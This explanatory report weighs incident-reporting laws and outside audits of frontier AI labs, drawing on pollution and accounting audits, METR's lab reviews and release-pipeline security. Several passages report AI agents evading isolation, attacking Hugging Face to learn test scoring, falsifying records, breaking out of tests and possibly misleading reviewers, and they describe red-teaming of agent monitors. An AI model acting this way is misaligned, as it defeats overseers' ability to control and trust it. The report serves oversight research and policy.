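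The objection is much weaker for frontier AI because there are so few labs. If five labs each had 80 incidents a year, the number in California's complaint, the state would receive 400 reports, fewer than two per working day. NASA's aviation reporting system handles around 100,000 a year.

Near misses could greatly raise the total, depending on how the law counts them. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs of one test. The law could require 19 reports for these, 10 or one. One report per underlying fault would be best, because the institute had one problem to fix, an internet connection without proper limits. Counting by fault would also have combined Anthropic's seven bad runs into a few reports.

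Deadlines could also depend on severity, as they do in the EU's Code of Practice. A lab could have 72 hours to report any theft of weights, and any event in which its model or a thief reached something belonging to someone else. Near misses that stayed inside the company could be reported later. California's largest developers already send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and could add a list of near misses with little extra work.

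Agency staff would still have to read and understand the reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Without technical staff to do that sorting, a wider reporting duty would give the state little beyond more reports.

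## Do outside auditors find faults, and does their access add risk?

A reporting law relies on a lab to notice an incident and report it. Auditors are supposed to find what the lab missed or withheld, but they can do so only if they search thoroughly and report honestly. Outside reviewers haven't worked inside labs long enough to have much of a track record, so the best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from older kinds of audit.

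### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat makes many industrial plants hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and send the readings to the state regulator. The plant normally picks and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

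In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Auditors in the old system routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually too high. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

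The experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, so the result can't be explained by honest auditors happening to work for cleaner plants. But the experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking all at once, so the effect of each change is unknown. The plants also knew that the reports went to a regulator that could punish them. A lab whose audit report goes mainly to its own board has less reason to respond.

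Illinois's law presumably lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Assigning auditors at random would be awkward with about five labs and a handful of qualified auditors, but a state could still choose each lab's auditor, as California would choose embedded evaluators under its ASSURE Act.

Repeat measurements are harder to use at AI labs. An engineer can measure smoke again the next day, but no instrument can accurately measure how well a lab manages catastrophic risk. Checks of a release pipeline are easier to repeat, because a second team could look up the approval records for the same 40 releases and compare its answer with the first team's.

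### How often accountants' audits fall short

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator that Brundage and colleagues want to imitate, re-examines a selection of finished audits. Its most serious category of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, mostly covers cases in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives the latest rates for the largest firms, published in August 2026. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024.

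Faults are even more common in audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports them in 66% of the audits inspected in 2025.

These rates don't represent all audits, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review for being risky. The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but notes that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

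The sudden improvement at the Big Four has made some people suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that progress sped up as the deficiency rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. KPMG, the weakest of the four in 2025, did better than any of them had in 2024. Over the same period, the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration, according to Ellis (2026) in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*. The audits may have improved, the inspections may have become more lenient, or both, and the published rates don't show which.

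The trade associations worry that weak audits would give false comfort, and these figures support that worry. Accountants have licences, detailed standards and more than 20 years of inspections, yet inspectors still find audit opinions without enough evidence. AI auditors, who have none of these yet, would probably do worse at first. The figures are also a reason to inspect the auditors, since without inspections nobody outside the audit firms would know about the problem.

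### LiteLLM's certificates

Attackers put malware into LiteLLM on March 24, 2026. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) found that the next day, LiteLLM's website still advertised that the company had passed SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the usual proof of good security. LiteLLM had used Delve, a startup that sells software to speed up certification.

By March 19, an anonymous writer called deepdelver had accused the startup Delve, in a piece titled *Delve*, of producing fake evidence for its customers and of writing the auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without real checks. Delve denied this. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarity between its customers' reports to standard industry templates, and that several customers said they were moving to rivals. LiteLLM joined them on March 30. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup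 LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* says LiteLLM planned to get new certificates through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and to choose an independent auditor itself.

The accusations against Delve remain disputed, and the coverage doesn't establish that anyone faked LiteLLM's evidence. Even a properly earned certificate would have done little to stop the attack, which came through a security scanner that most auditors would have welcomed.

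A buyer who saw the two certificates on LiteLLM's website had no practical way to tell whether the auditors had done a careful examination. The Gujarat researchers dealt with that problem by repeating some of the auditors' work, and somebody would have to do the same for AI audits.

### METR's terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR is the outside group with the most experience inside American labs. METR says it is funded by donations and doesn't charge the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. In 2026, the terms of its reviews varied widely.

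| Review in 2026 | Length and staff | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Four weeks | The companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Some redactions |
| Agent monitoring at Anthropic (by March) and OpenAI (July–August) | Three weeks each; one person, then two | Internal systems and staff; at OpenAI, the code as well | OpenAI received a private 61-page report; a public account followed |
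| Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI, July–August | Six days on site; three people | About 1,300 transcripts; talks with nine researchers | OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, August–October | Eleven weeks; equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data, about 15 interviews and the private risk report | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
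| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October | A light review | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto publication; it redacted nothing |

The first of these, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, opens with a summary of whether the companies removed anything important to the conclusions. This lets readers know whether the missing evidence matters, even though they can't see it. METR has used the same approach since.

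Anthropic loosened its terms for outside reviewers in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the older terms, which gave the company a veto, and expected later reviews to have different terms. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

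### What the reviews turned up

OpenAI asked METR to study how its agents behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal its answers. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, though only in small trials.

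It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have published on its own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page report and METR's 91-page one both came out on August 26. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis.

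The review improved because METR pointed out gaps in the evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected. After METR raised the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. If an auditor had accepted the first batch, its report would have covered only the agents that OpenAI's search happened to find.

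METR's review still had two limits. The agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so METR didn't judge whether staff should have stopped the tests in June. That question matters more for operational security than the agents' motives do. There was also too much material for METR to read by hand, so it delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers had been running. METR found errors in the reviewing agents' work and says it can't rule out that they misled it on purpose.

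Anthropic found the transcripts that revealed its fourth incident while staff were gathering material for a review by METR. METR's reviewers didn't find the incident themselves, but the company might not have looked there again without them. Anthropic then signed an agreement for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

METR's longest review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up was large but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

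METR estimates, using a slightly different measure, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

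This is close to the ideal case for an auditor who can read secrets. Someone who had seen the private version could tell readers that the public statement, though not false, was overconfident. The public still has to take METR's word for much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

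*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) and METR's (2026) account of the earlier exercise at Anthropic reported several new weaknesses in how the two companies monitored their own agents. Anthropic had fixed some of its weaknesses by late March. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked. Someone ought to verify the patches, given how long OpenAI took to finish its repairs after the Axios attack.

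The reviews also changed what Anthropic published. After commenting on Anthropic's February risk report, METR released a second version of its review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR (2026) promised a further update if the revisions differed from what it expected.

So outside reviewers can find problems that companies hadn't found or hadn't disclosed, even in a few weeks. That counts against the objection that only a lab's own engineers know enough to find faults. It doesn't yet show that auditors can find faults in a release pipeline, because none of these reviews was meant to examine how OpenAI or Anthropic publishes software.

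### Independence without a fee

METR doesn't charge the labs, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat system. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can withdraw, and has close social ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees.

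Even a reviewer that doesn't need a lab's money depends on being invited back. METR is unusually frank about this in its Hugging Face report. It says it was aware that harsh treatment might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's threshold a week after its staff finished eleven weeks of work at the company. One such case doesn't prove that METR is independent, but it counts against the critics, because so much of the evidence was secret that a captured auditor would have had an easy excuse to say nothing. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, because only a law can give an evaluator a right of access that the company can't take away.

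### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the firings on October 2 and mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave its public account a week later.

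Chan (2026) reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what the researchers had shared or with whom.

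Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

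An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. If OpenAI is right, the case shows that an auditor's presence can lead staff to share more than the company agreed to. If the researchers are right, it shows that a company can punish people for helping an auditor. Either way, employees who read about the case may say less in private interviews, which auditors depend on heavily.

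Written permission would remove much of the doubt. Anthropic's September agreement with METR expressly allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. An audit law could go further and protect any employee who answers an accredited auditor's questions. The company would still be free to discipline someone who sends confidential documents elsewhere.

### What outside access has already cost

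Two leaks are relevant to whether auditors' access adds risk, although neither came from an auditor. The first was at Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to track how people navigated its website for API customers. In November 2025 an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and copied a dataset that included OpenAI customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. It contained no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI told its customers the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

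Counting clicks doesn't require names or email addresses. If OpenAI had sent Mixpanel random identifiers and kept the list of names itself, the thief would have got much less personal data.

In the second, more alarming case, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. They had reportedly got in through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that vendor. The reports described people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

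These cases support the general objection that each outside party adds a way in, but they support the specific objection to auditors less well. Labs already have many suppliers with standing access to data or models, and one more team of six would add little to that total. However, an auditor who examines a whole company sees more useful secrets than Mixpanel did, including a list of the company's known weaknesses. An AAL-2 auditor's working papers would probably be more useful to a thief than a table of email addresses.

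No publicly known theft from a frontier lab has come through a safety auditor. That is mildly reassuring at best, because there have been so few auditors, and a lab might not be able to detect the theft of an auditor's notes. Irregular, an outside tester, did cause harm in another way, by running badly isolated test systems for several labs.

### Working on site and keeping fewer copies

The simplest safeguard is to have auditors examine the evidence at the lab. METR's staff worked on OpenAI's premises during the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic gives the METR team company computers and desks. The lab can then log what the auditors open, stop them from copying files to their own machines, and close their accounts when they leave. Someone who broke into METR's network would find METR's notes but not the lab's records.

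Auditors can also limit which of their own staff know confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects against careless talk as well as theft, because fewer people know about the model.

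An audit of the release pipeline requires less sensitive material than most audits. The auditor can check who approved a release, which machine built it and what can use the signing key without touching the key or seeing any weights. The auditor can confirm that the tested model is the one in service by comparing two hashes, which would not help anyone steal the model. The list of faults is probably the most sensitive thing the auditor would handle, and the lab could keep the only full copy.

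These measures have drawbacks for the auditor. A lab that supplies the laptop can see which files the auditor is reading and guess what the report will criticise. An auditor who takes nothing away may also have trouble proving later what the records said. The lab could store the evidence while the auditor keeps a hash of each file, which would expose any later change.

Redaction is the last step in protecting secrets and the safeguard most open to abuse. OpenAI let METR print only 30 of more than 100 raw excerpts of agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others. An audit law could require a statement like METR's, which is a simple protection because it tells readers when important evidence is missing.

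### Auditing software that changes every day

Even a quick review is out of date by the time it is published. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring covered the system as of July 21 and came out 93 days later, after OpenAI had made changes. METR's view on whether Anthropic's July 15 models had crossed a threshold appeared after 113 days. Gemini CLI would have had about 13 stable releases in the first period and 16 in the second, not counting nightly releases.

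Suppose a lab publishes a tool every day, and once a year an auditor examines 40 of the 365 releases, picked at random. If 18 releases skipped a required review, the auditor has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one release skipped it, the chance is 11%. A yearly audit is therefore quite good at finding repeated lapses but likely to miss an isolated one, even though a single lapse is usually enough for an attacker.

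The PCAOB inspects accounting firms on a similar schedule, annually if they audit more than 100 public companies and once every three years if they audit fewer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Annual inspection suits accounting because companies close their accounts once a year.

A serious incident can prompt a review instead. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and published four weeks later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to routinely lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Such a review can find the causes of a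 failure and check whether the company has finished the repairs. But it starts only after somebody has noticed the failure, usually after the damage is done.

Only continuous checks can keep up with daily releases, and most of them can be automated. A program can block a package that contains an unapproved file, or raise an alarm when a version appears that no approved build produced. But it can miss problems its developers didn't anticipate, and an alarm doesn't help if staff dismiss it, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27. Embedded evaluators can exercise more judgement, but this means giving outsiders permanent access.

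| Kind of check | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Access it gives outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Faults that last for months, such as OpenAI's certificates in ordinary code repositories | A rule that the company relaxed last week | A few weeks a year |
| Review after an event | The cause of a known failure, and unfinished repairs | Failures that nobody has noticed | Weeks or months after each event |
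| Automatic continuous check | An unapproved file, account or release, within minutes | Faults that nobody wrote a check for | None, if the lab runs it |
| Embedded evaluators | Ignored alarms and pressure to skip steps | Whatever the lab keeps from them | Permanent |

The objection about pace is right about yearly audits on their own, but it is much weaker against an audit of the automatic checks. An auditor who has tested the program that approves releases doesn't have to approve each one. The auditor could ask the lab to prepare a harmless release containing one forbidden file, send it through the pipeline and see whether anything stops it. The result would stay useful through hundreds of ordinary releases, as long as the program and its settings stayed the same.

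The auditor then needs to know when the settings change. A lab could send an automatic notice whenever someone changed the approval rule, added a publishing account, gave a new job access to the signing key or switched off a check. Ordinary releases wouldn't affect the audit's findings, but any of these changes would suspend the related finding until someone had reviewed the change. LiteLLM's decision in October to let any two engineers approve a release would have triggered a notice the same day, but someone would still have had to read it and object before the attacker used the stolen tokens.
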